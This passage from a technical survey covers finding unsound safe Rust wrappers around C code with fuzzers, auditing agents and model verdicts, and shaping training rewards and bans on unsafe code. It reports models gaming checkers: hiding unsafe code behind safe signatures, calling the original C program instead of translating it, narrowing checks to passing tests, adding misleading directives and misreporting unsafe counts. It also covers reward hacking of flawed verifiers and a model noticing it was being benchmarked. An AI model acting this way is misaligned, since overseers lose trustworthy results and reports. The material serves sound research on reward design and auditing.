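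Library fuzzers, including RULF, RuMono, FRIES and deepSURF, also build call sequences, but then run each one on many random inputs. RULF connects functions whenever the result of one fits an argument of another. deepSURF uses a language model to help write the sequences. Miri is too slow to run that many inputs, so a fuzzer needs compiled code and a sanitizer. Miri can still replay a small set of varied inputs that a fuzzer has collected at full speed.

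Generated callers would expose some of the four forms more easily than others. `hex_digit` is easy to catch because almost any random `usize` is out of range. `PathString` is feasible if the generator can drop a buffer while something derived from it still exists. For `copy_struct`, the generator has to choose the type as well as the arguments, and one that tries only integers will miss the duplicated `String`. `Counter` needs a generator that starts threads, not one that only produces single-threaded call sequences.

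Generating tests for translated programs is also awkward. A command-line tool such as `cat` has no public library interface to call, and a function like `dot_or_dotdot` is private to its module, so the generated tests would have to go inside the translated module. Tests there can also change private fields, which the generator should avoid by only calling functions.

Momeu and Sen add that signature-based fuzzers leave out crates that depend on a foreign library. They also point out that a soundness bug often depends on a rule of that library that does not appear in any signature, such as which call frees a buffer. A generator could still produce the right order of calls by chance, but an agent that can read the C code has a reason to prefer that order.

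## Agents that search for a safe program that breaks the wrapper

A coding agent can read a safe function and the C code behind it, work out which rule the signature fails to enforce, and write a program that breaks the rule. Momeu and Sen measured how well agents do this. A sanitizer or Miri checks the program, so confirming the bug doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Their agents examined bindings, which are Rust libraries that let Rust programs use a library still written in C. A binding usually has two layers. The lower layer, normally generated from the C headers, declares the C functions, which can only be called in an unsafe block. The upper layer wraps them in safe functions and types. Whoever writes it has to express in Rust's types the rules that are found only in the C library's documentation or code. In `ssh2`, for example, the safe method `auth_methods` returns a string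 whose memory the C library frees the next time anyone calls the method. The compiler allows the second call while the first string is still in use.

The same problem arises when a translator gives a C function a safe signature. But people wrote most of these bindings, so the bugs found in them help evaluate the search method but don't show how often translators write unsound wrappers.

### From a safe signature to freed memory

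OpenSSL is a C library for encryption that also verifies certificates, such as those that websites present. Its Rust binding does this through a context object with two relevant methods, simplified here:

```rust
pub fn init(&mut self, store: &Store, cert: &X509, chain: &Chain,
            work: impl FnOnce(&mut Self) -> Result<(), ErrorStack>)
            -> Result<(), ErrorStack>

/// Works only inside a call to `init`.
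pub fn verify_cert(&mut self) -> Result<bool, ErrorStack>
```

In C, a program may use the context only between one call that sets it up and another that clears it. `init` makes both calls and runs the caller's function `work` in between. The comment on `verify_cert` states the rule, but the method isn't marked `unsafe`. This condensed version of the agent's program is a witness:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
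fn main() {
    let mut ctx = X509StoreContext::new().unwrap();
    {
        let (store, cert, chain) = make_inputs();              // 1
        ctx.init(&store, &cert, &chain, |_| Ok(())).unwrap();  // 2
    }                                                          // 3
    let _ = ctx.verify_cert();                                 // 4
}
```

1. Safe code creates a certificate, which OpenSSL keeps in its own memory along with a reference count.
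2. `init` borrows the certificate, and OpenSSL stores its address in the context. When `work` returns, OpenSSL's clean-up function clears the chain and the verification settings but leaves the certificate's address where it is. The compiler considers the borrow finished.
3. The block ends, so Rust drops the certificate and OpenSSL frees it.
4. `verify_cert` follows the old address and raises the reference count, which writes to freed memory.

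AddressSanitizer reports a four-byte write to freed memory and shows that the certificate's destructor freed it. The program also crashes with an ordinary copy of OpenSSL.

`PathString` had a similar untracked borrow, but its repair wouldn't have been enough here. The agent found that calling `verify_cert` after `init` is UB even when all three arguments are still alive, because OpenSSL then reads the settings it has just cleared. A lifetime parameter on the context would still allow that call. The maintainers instead made the clean-up step erase the certificate's address as well, so that the late call returns an error, and they didn't have to change any signatures.

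### How the agents worked

For each audit, an agent gets a container with the source code and compilers set up for Miri and the sanitizers. The sanitizers also cover the C library. The agent can read the internet but can't post anything. It decides what to read and usually divides the files among other agents.

Momeu and Sen also wrote rules for turning a suspicion into a finding. Each finding must cover one root cause, be limited to what its evidence supports, and include the strongest evidence the bug allows, usually a program and its stored output. If the claim is about a safe function, the program must be a witness, whose `forbid` line makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. An agent may drop a suspicion only if it has evidence against the bug itself, and failing to trigger the bug doesn't count.

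To see which instructions mattered, they ran 24 audits of `git2`, the binding to the Git library libgit2. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, with three audits for each prompt. Some prompts included the rules, and some set a target of 25 acceptable findings. The table gives selected results. An unknown defect is a memory error or other fault that the project's issue tracker didn't already describe.

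| Model | Added to the request | Unknown defects in each audit | Findings that met the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | nothing | 18, 0, 14 | 31% |
| DeepSeek | rules | 2, 7, 9 | 78% |
| DeepSeek | target | 30, 30, 22 | 35% |
| DeepSeek | full prompt | 14, 20, 18 | 74% |
| Opus | nothing | 15, 19, 28 | 51% |
| Opus | full prompt | 12, 18, 16 | 81% |

DeepSeek found more defects when the prompt included a target and documented them better when the prompt included the rules. The full prompt did not help Opus find more defects. With the full prompt, DeepSeek found about as many unknown defects as Opus at a quarter of the cost, $0.17 each compared with $0.67.

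False alarms were rare. The 24 audits produced 838 findings, many of them repeats of the same defects, and a judge rated one false and nine unclear. The judge, Claude Fable 5.2, is a language model from the company that makes Opus, and it only read the findings. No person graded them. Agents checked a random sample of 50 findings by rerunning their programs. Seventeen findings had no complete program to run, and the programs for 31 of the other 33 reproduced the stored result.

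Agents often recognised a bug by reading alone. They filed 505 findings on defects that a sanitizer or Miri confirmed in at least one audit, and they filed 231 of these without running anything. Some of the 231 only pointed to an existing report, so the number overstates how often agents found a bug by reading. In 15 of its 18 audits, DeepSeek's reasoning included statements that it was taking part in a benchmark, and sometimes the conclusion that the open issues were the answers it would be graded on. Momeu and Sen therefore judged discovery by the previously unknown defects.

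### Sixteen libraries and their maintainers

They then audited 16 widely used Rust libraries. Most are bindings, such as those for the database SQLite and the JavaScript engine V8, and a few wrap the operating system's interface. The agents found 225 cases of UB, 202 of them using programs that contain no unsafe code. They also found 36 unsafe functions whose documentation leaves out a condition or a justification, and 23 places where a wrapper behaves differently from the code it wraps.

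| What the interface failed to ensure | Cases of UB |
|---|---|
| Lengths, indices, pointers and data are valid | 66 |
| References don't outlive their memory | 60 |
| Objects stay on one thread or behind their lock | 23 |
| No conflicting pointers to the same memory | 21 |
| Callbacks run at a safe time and on the right thread | 14 |
| Integer conversions keep the value | 12 |
| Types match in size, alignment and layout | 9 |
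| Each object is freed once, by the right side | 8 |
| Other | 12 |

All four forms of unsound wrapper fit into these rows. One of the thread bugs is a false `Send` claim in `git2`. libgit2 doesn't allow two threads to use the same repository at once, so the Rust type for a repository is `Send` but not `Sync`. A `Diff`, which compares two versions of the files, contains a pointer to the repository, yet the binding declared `Diff` to be `Send`. Safe code could therefore move a diff to a second thread while the first kept using the repository. ThreadSanitizer reported the race in all ten runs, but the program finished normally without it. The repair removed the claim. Rudra would probably miss this bug for the same reason as `Counter`.

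Momeu and Sen have reported 83 findings so far and reran the program for each one. Maintainers fixed 26 of these, including all ten in `mlua`, and rejected none; the rest are still open. The maintainers' responses are better evidence than the model judge's grades, although an open report isn't a confirmation. Maintainers had independently fixed another 30 findings by the time Momeu and Sen checked again.

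The audits cost $1,341 at list prices, or $4.86 per finding, excluding one library with no cost record. The median audit cost $44. For UnsafeChecker, Yin and colleagues had people turn warnings into witnesses, which the agent does here as part of the search. Nobody ran a static analyser or a fuzzer on the same versions of these libraries, so it isn't known which bugs only the agents could have found.

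### Bindings that agents wrote

The auditor is an addition to Crustify, a system in which agents write the bindings. In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) used the system to wrap 41.9% of libgit2's public interface for $2,308 and 42.8% of the public interface of ffmpeg, a C library for audio and video, for $2,120, with one developer supervising. This is closer to translation than the handwritten libraries are, since models wrote the wrappers, though the C code underneath is unchanged.

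To assess safety, Crustify uses a tool called ffimap to count the unsafe functions and raw pointers that a binding exposes to its users. Its agents also write four groups of tests, one of which tries to break the safe functions from code that forbids `unsafe`. They run the tests under sanitizers, and also use Miri for those that involve no C code, which are less than a third of the total. Other agents then review each batch, and a suspected case of UB counts only if they can reproduce it.

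The tests execute 98.92% of the Rust code in the libgit2 binding and 99.07% in the ffmpeg one. Reviewers still found and fixed 10 bugs that safe code could trigger, six in the libgit2 binding and four in the ffmpeg one. They also found 11 bugs that callers could trigger while following an unsafe function's documentation. The tests that reviewers added raised coverage by only 1.55 and 1.09 percentage points, so earlier tests had probably executed most of the faulty lines.

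One bug shows how that can happen. Git identifies objects by hashes, which take 20 bytes in SHA-1 repositories and 32 in SHA-256 repositories. A safe function let callers insert a SHA-256 identifier into a directory listing for a SHA-1 repository, and the C code wrote past the end of its buffer. Inserting a SHA-1 identifier runs the same wrapper without harm, just as calling `hex_digit` with the indices 0 to 15 runs every line of it without harm. The wrapper now rejects identifiers of the wrong kind.

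Momeu and colleagues call the defects they found a lower bound, and the number of unsound functions that remain is unknown. They also ran their reviewers on 19 of the 64 source files in the handwritten `git2` and, in about 1.4 hours, found 25 bugs reachable from safe code. That count isn't directly comparable with the ten bugs found in Crustify's bindings, because those were in code still being written, while `git2` is a published library and only part of it was reviewed.

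The Crustify agents worked under pressure to reduce `unsafe`. They ran ffimap, which counts unsafe functions, on their own batches, and reviewers filed a report for any exposed unsafe function that a safe one could replace. This is one of the few documented cases of models writing unsound safe functions while a tool counted their unsafe ones. But Crustify had no comparison run without the count, and simple mistakes would be enough to explain all ten bugs.

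Despite this pressure, the agents chose to leave 42 functions in the libgit2 binding marked `unsafe`. Of these, 35 read or change settings shared by the whole process, which libgit2 doesn't protect against simultaneous access, so safe versions would have made data races possible. The agents also put each unsafe operation in its own small block. As a result, cargo-geiger, an older counter, reports 93% more unsafe expressions than in `git2`, although the blocks span 17% fewer lines.

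Momeu and colleagues stopped using OpenAI's models because the guardrails kept interrupting agents that were writing programs to trigger memory errors.

### Asking a model for a verdict

Another approach is to ask a model whether a safe function meets the conditions of the unsafe functions it calls, without searching for a witness. In *Safe4U*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that breaks this question into small parts. They first studied the standard library and the 500 most downloaded Rust libraries, and sorted the conditions into 16 types, such as "not null" or "aligned". They also listed 34 patterns a function can use to guarantee these conditions.

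For the unchecked `hex_digit`, Safe4U would work roughly like this:

1. Ordinary analysis tools collect the function's code, the types involved and the documented conditions of `get_unchecked`.
2. The model splits the documentation into single conditions and classifies each. "The index must be below the length" is a numeric relation.
3. For each pattern that could guarantee the condition, the model gets a worked example and a counterexample, and answers yes or no. Here it would look for an explicit check, and then for surrounding code that limits the index.
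4. Safe4U combines the answers:

```text
guaranteed(condition) = yes, if at least one pattern gets a yes
sound(function)       = yes, if every condition is guaranteed
```

`hex_digit` has neither a check nor a limit, so the correct verdict is unsound. Safe4U also reports the unmet condition, so a programmer knows what to fix.

The two combining rules have opposite effects on errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers each question wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the others. If a condition has three patterns and none applies, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a sound function has five conditions with one pattern each, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A function with more conditions gives the model more opportunities to be wrong.

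Li and colleagues made unsound examples by taking functions that relied on their callers to meet a condition and deleting `unsafe` from the signatures. The translated coreutils functions have the same fault, so the test suits this subject well. The test left out functions that were unsafe for other reasons, such as dereferencing a raw pointer.

On real code, Safe4U recognised 9 of 11 unsound functions from the CVE catalogue. A scan of 2,849 safe wrappers in popular libraries found 22 new cases, and maintainers confirmed and fixed 16. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,827 wrappers are unsound, so the scan doesn't show what share of unsound wrappers Safe4U misses.

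Safe4U skips unsafe functions that have no documented safety conditions, and translated code contains many of these. It also shows the model only the signatures of other functions. Safe4U would have difficulty with `PathString`, because the lifetime disappears inside `init`, while the unsafe call is in `slice`.

### Safety comments and what a witness settles

Rust programmers are supposed to write a comment above each unsafe block that explains why it is sound. A translator could write this:

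```rust
pub fn hex_digit(i: usize) -> u8 {
    // SAFETY: `i` is half a byte, so it is always below 16.
    unsafe { *HEX.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The comment is true of `print_byte`, but the signature doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues chose their sound examples partly because each had a safety comment, then deleted all comments around the unsafe calls so that the model couldn't rely on them. Choosing examples this way is reasonable for popular, well-reviewed libraries, but a model can write a comment as easily as the code below it. Crustify's reviewers corrected 19 safety conditions or justifications that other agents had written or left incomplete.

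An automated reviewer can also accept a bad justification, as CodeRabbit did for the extended lifetime in Bun's HTTP client. Measuring how easily comments mislead a model would require an experiment that gives it the same functions with true comments, false comments and no comments.

Models can reach different verdicts even without comments. Momeu and Sen gave two models the same instructions and the same 17 findings about incomplete documentation of unsafe functions. One model rated 14 of the findings trivial, and the other rated 14 real.

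A false comment can discourage an agent from trying index 16, but it can't change what happens when a program passes that index. Anyone can compile the witness and run it under Miri without trusting the model that wrote it, but they have to check that the program calls the real function and not a copy. They also rely on the tool that reports the error. Momeu and colleagues saw false alarms from BorrowSanitizer at the boundary between Rust and C, and in the 16 libraries BorrowSanitizer confirmed 13 of the 225 cases.

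Carrott, Ayoun and Raad (2025) present RUXt, a tool that produces witnesses without a language model. It analyses a library mathematically and, for each case of UB it finds, outputs a safe program that triggers it. They prove that every case RUXt reports is real. So far it handles only a small model of Rust.

Failing to find a safe program that breaks a wrapper doesn't prove that the wrapper is sound. DeepSeek's three audits of `git2` with the full prompt together found 25 unknown defects, and a single audit missed seven or eight of them on average. Across all 24 audits, 15 of the 51 unknown defects were found only once. Agents also listed 716 suspicions that they hadn't filed. The judge disagreed with the decision not to file in 104 cases, mostly because the agent had suspected a real bug but couldn't write a program that triggered it.

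## Putting a soundness check in the reward, or forbidding unsafe code

If a reward favours unsound wrappers, the obvious fix is to check for them and give no reward when one is found. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) does something similar for Python, training a model on programming problems and lowering the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings from a static analyser. The other direct fix is to forbid unsafe code altogether, which leaves the translator none to put inside a wrapper.

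### How often the checker has to succeed

The invented reward that charged 0.01 for each `unsafe` gave 0.99 to the unsound wrapper, 0.90 to the sound rewrite with a bug and 0.79 to the honest unsafe function. Suppose a checker now catches the wrapper with probability *d*, and a caught wrapper earns zero. Its average reward is 0.99 · (1 − *d*), which is

```text
below 0.90 when  d > 1 - 0.90/0.99 = 0.091
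below 0.79 when  d > 1 - 0.79/0.99 = 0.202
```

The rewrite earns a higher expected reward than the wrapper once the checker catches more than about 9% of wrappers, and the honest function does so once the checker catches more than about 20%.

Those are thresholds for the average reward, and GRPO doesn't train on the reward directly. It divides by the standard deviation of the group, which a single zero makes about five times larger. In the group of three, a missed wrapper has an advantage of +1.18 and a caught one −1.41, so getting caught costs little more than getting away with it gains. Averaging the advantages gives much higher thresholds:

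| Wrapper compared with | Threshold by average reward | Threshold by average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rewrite with a bug | 9% | 33% |
| Honest unsafe function | 20% | 55% |

According to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. The lower thresholds apply to that variant.

UnsafeChecker found about 70% of the known vulnerabilities in its benchmark, which suggests that even 55% is achievable. But people wrote that code before anyone had a reason to get past UnsafeChecker, so it may catch a smaller share when a model is rewarded for passing its checks.

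### Training favours the wrappers that the checker misses

Suppose a model writes ten unsound wrappers. Seven are unchecked reads like the one in `hex_digit`, which the checker always catches, and three extend a lifetime like `PathString`, which it never catches. The detection rate is 70%. The unchecked reads each get a reward of 0, and the lifetime extensions each get 0.99, more than the honest function. Training therefore makes unchecked reads rarer and lifetime extensions more common, until the detection rate is close to zero even though the checker hasn't changed.

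Controlled experiments show the same effect. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers using a deliberately broken checker. When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. When it accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the result as 0.6% correct answers, compared with 85.6% under a working checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models kept doing the arithmetic but stopped improving at 64.3%.

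A low initial error rate did not prevent damage, which depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model already produced it. Unsound wrappers carry both risks. If the checker always misses a certain kind of unsound wrapper, that kind gets full marks every time, and models already wrap unsafe operations without being trained to, as GPT-5.4 did with the kernel's memory-reading helper.

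However, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found little harm from training with tests that accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with such tests on 250 short Python tasks, and a second copy on the same tasks with about a hundred different, automatically generated tests each. After 400 steps, the first copy was only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks, and the share of its rewarded programs that were wrong hadn't grown. That share didn't grow in two other small models either.

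Zhang's claims cover only small models and short training, and nobody appears to have run the experiment on Rust. A model could also learn a more reusable exploit in Rust than it could from a weak Python test. The wrong programs that such a test accepts for one task are no use on the next, whereas a wrapper like `view` works on almost any function that receives a pointer. The wrapper is therefore probably closer to the word "python".

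A language model used as the checker can be exploited by the model it rewards. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained to check mathematical answers did well on a fixed test set, but the model it was rewarding learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted, and training collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge gave too much credit to phrases that announce reasoning, and 94% of the outputs turned into "Thought Process:". A translator graded by a system like Safe4U could likewise learn which safety comments get approved.

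One option is to retrain the checker on the cases it missed. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that no longer caused any of the eight earlier collapses after such retraining, but a new search still found phrases that made it accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. Another option is to use a better checker on some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker on every tenth step meant that training was delayed rather than stuck at a plateau, but preventing collapse took a correct checker on every second step. For Rust, the better checker would be an agent that searches for witnesses. Running it on every second step would take a lot of compute, and a single audit still misses bugs.

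A function with 20 callers and a sound wrapper also earns 0.99, but if the checker wrongly flags it more than 20% of the time, marking the function `unsafe` earns a higher reward on average. UnsafeChecker's benchmark doesn't show how often it flags sound functions. But many of its false alarms came from arithmetic on sizes and offsets, so the penalty would fall heavily on code that checks its buffers carefully.

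Models also learn to avoid false alarms. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. A translation model might write simpler code that the analyser can follow, which would be welcome, or it might pass pointers through integers, where UnsafeChecker loses track of them. Cancelling the reward only for a confirmed witness would avoid nearly all false alarms, but it would catch fewer unsound wrappers.

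### What an honest mark should cost

Without a checker, the honest function scores 0.20 below the wrapper, only because of the penalty for `unsafe`. If the penalty is removed, the honest function scores 1 and the wrapper averages 1 − *d*, so the honest function scores higher at any detection rate above zero. If the checker always misses a certain kind of wrapper, the two versions tie, and the model gains nothing by moving towards that kind. With the penalty, a model that finds such a wrapper gains 0.20. An honest unsafe function should therefore never score below one that hides its unsafe code.

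Some published criteria do the opposite. The first criterion in *From C to Idiomatic Rust* forbids `unsafe` in function signatures but allows an `unsafe` block inside a function where the operation needs one. That is the right aim for a wrapper that meets every safety condition itself. But a check on signatures alone fails the version of `dot_or_dotdot` that is correctly marked `unsafe` and passes the unsound one. Tadesse and colleagues warn translators against this sort of superficial cleanup.

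If the charge is dropped, nothing rewards the effort of redesigning the code, but a bonus could. Suppose a translation earns an extra 0.2 if it passes every test and contains no `unsafe` anywhere, including in callers. A finished rewrite then earns 1.20, while the honest function and the missed wrapper both earn 1.00. The wrapper can't earn the bonus as long as the grader inspects the wrapper's own `unsafe` block. A ban goes further and rejects any translation that contains an `unsafe` block.

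### Six interpreters without unsafe code

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) tried forbidding unsafe code in translations of realistically sized programs. Their system, Reboot, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language.

Reboot first shrinks the C program by removing one language feature after another, such as regular expressions or exceptions, until only a trivial interpreter is left. Agents translate that version into Rust, then restore the features step by step, testing a complete program each time. One agent translates, a second runs the tests and looks for cheating, and a third reviews the code and rejects unsafe blocks. A manager agent sends the work back until it passes, and asks a person when it gets stuck.

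It got stuck on `picoc`, which interprets a subset of C. The reviewing agent found 83 unsafe blocks, and the translating agent replied that some were unavoidable because of calls to the operating system. The researcher supervising the run refused to allow any and told the translating agent to use established Rust libraries for those calls. The agent then reported that the improvements were complete, with four unsafe blocks left inside safe wrappers. The researcher rejected those too.

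Under pressure to remove `unsafe`, the agent put the last of it behind safe signatures. A score based on signatures would have accepted the result. The published account doesn't show the four wrappers, so we can't say with confidence that they were unsound, but one is suspicious. It used `transmute` to turn integers into values of an enum, a type with a fixed list of permitted values. A number outside that list gives an invalid value, like a `bool` of 2. The researcher had the agent write an explicit conversion with an error for unsupported numbers. The other cases were `fork`, which duplicates a running process, and `ftruncate`, which changes the length of an open file. The Rust version of `picoc` stops with an error message if a program calls either.

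All six final translations contain no unsafe blocks and pass all the tests that Reboot had. Wang and colleagues also wrote tests that the agents never saw:

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Unseen tests passed | Hours | Model cost | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 78.8% | 36 | $714 | 1 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 78.6% | 28 | $463 | 1 |
| wren | 8,325 | 91.8% | 46 | $950 | 8 |
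| picoc | 8,486 | 69.5% | 46 | $971 | 4 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 74.8% | 45 | $958 | 4 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 61.6% | 91 | $1,782 | 11 |

An intervention took about five minutes and consisted of written instructions; nobody edited the code by hand. The failures on unseen tests are ordinary wrong behaviour, which safe Rust doesn't prevent. It is unknown whether the ban made them more frequent, because no comparison run allowed unsafe code.

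The ban prevented memory corruption in a test by Wang and colleagues, who put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the C version of `mujs`, a JavaScript interpreter, and translated it to Rust. None of the 20 corrupted memory in the Rust version. Fourteen were gone, four had turned into crashes of another kind, and two still exhausted the stack as they had in C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorized the public fixes for some of them.

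Reboot also translated `tail` and `split`, two coreutils programs that C2SaferRust had translated. Its versions pass all the tests and declare no raw pointers, compared with 297 and 214 in C2SaferRust's versions, so they can't contain a safe function that takes any raw pointer, like `dot_or_dotdot`.

The reported slowdown is moderate. Five of the interpreters had median test times 28% to 51% longer than in C, and `pocketpy` was faster. These figures need confirming because the detailed timings don't match them. For `awk`, the listed medians are 1.57 milliseconds in C and 1.51 in Rust, but the listed ratio is 151%, so at least one column must be wrong.

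A ban also leaves other shortcuts open. In a comparison run without the step-by-step reduction, the agent assigned to translate `pocketpy` wrote a Rust program that called the original C program instead of translating it. Safe Rust can start another program, so a search for `unsafe` would miss this shortcut. The testing process caught it. In a second attempt, the manager agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

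### What `forbid(unsafe_code)` enforces

Reboot relied on an agent to spot unsafe blocks, but the Rust compiler can do that itself:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]

static HEX: [u8; 16] = *b"0123456789abcdef";

pub fn hex_digit(i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *HEX.get_unchecked(i) }   // compile error
}
```

The first line applies to the whole crate and makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks, definitions of unsafe functions and lines such as `unsafe impl Sync for Counter {}`. A weaker directive, `deny`, also turns these into errors, but unlike `forbid`, it can be switched off with `allow` further down in the code.

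All four forms of unsound wrapper need one of the rejected constructs, so none can be written in such a crate. Functions correctly marked `unsafe` can't be written either, so there is no choice between marking the danger and hiding it.

The directive doesn't cover other crates. Code under `forbid` can still call `copy_struct` from the `remoteprocess` library and cause UB, because the program that demonstrates the function's unsoundness contains no unsafe code. Reboot's `picoc` makes some of its system calls through libraries that contain unsafe code. This is usually better than putting unsafe code in the translation itself, since many programs share those libraries and more people examine them. But wide use doesn't make a library sound, as Momeu and Sen's audits showed. A translator that may create new crates could also put its wrappers in a helper crate without the directive. The ban therefore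 has to cover every crate that the translator writes, and someone has to decide which outside libraries it may use.

Rewarding a translation for containing `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` doesn't help either. In *LLM4C2Rust*, Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026) had three OpenAI models translate the same seven coreutils programs and then revise the results with extracts from Rust's documentation. One of them, o3-mini, often added that directive or `#![deny(unsafe_code)]` to its output, in many cases while unsafe blocks remained. A crate that combines `forbid` with an unsafe block of its own doesn't compile, but the evaluation didn't require programs to build. It counted certain compiler errors and searched the source text for unsafe blocks.

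o3-mini's revisions did not always reduce the unsafe code. The number of unsafe lines rose from 52 to 66 in `cat` and from 0 to 12 in `pwd`. The model's own reports were also unreliable. For `tail`, its report listed a drop in raw pointer dereferences from 29 to 14, but the compiler-based count rose from 3 to 14.

A grader should therefore build the complete output and impose the ban itself. It can pass `-F unsafe_code` to the compiler for each crate the translator wrote, which has the same effect as the directive and doesn't depend on what the model put in the file. It should then run the tests on the resulting program.

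### Where a ban cannot work

Some translated code has to do things that safe Rust can't express. If existing C programs will keep calling a translated library, its functions must accept C's raw pointers and read through them. The compiler's ban on unsafe code also rejects the attribute that gives a function a fixed name so that C code can call it. A project that moves to Rust in stages has the same problem within a single program until all the C has been replaced.

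The operating system imposes similar limits. Sim and colleagues' ENCRUST doesn't change structures whose layout the kernel defines, because safe Rust types can't reproduce them. Device drivers often control hardware by writing to a fixed address, which requires dereferencing a raw pointer. Wang and colleagues also exclude interpreters that generate machine code while they run, because jumping into that code requires unsafe operations.

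A library might handle some of these jobs, but then the library contains the unsafe code. Dropping the feature, as with `fork` in `picoc`, works only when users can do without it.

The usual compromise is to split the program. One small crate holds the calls to C and to hardware, and every other crate is compiled with `forbid`. This only works if the translator can't freely add to the small crate. Otherwise it could move the unchecked `hex_digit` there and call it from everywhere else. Within the small crate, the reward still must not penalize functions correctly marked `unsafe`, and each safe function still needs a search for witnesses, though this search covers far less code than one over the whole translation.
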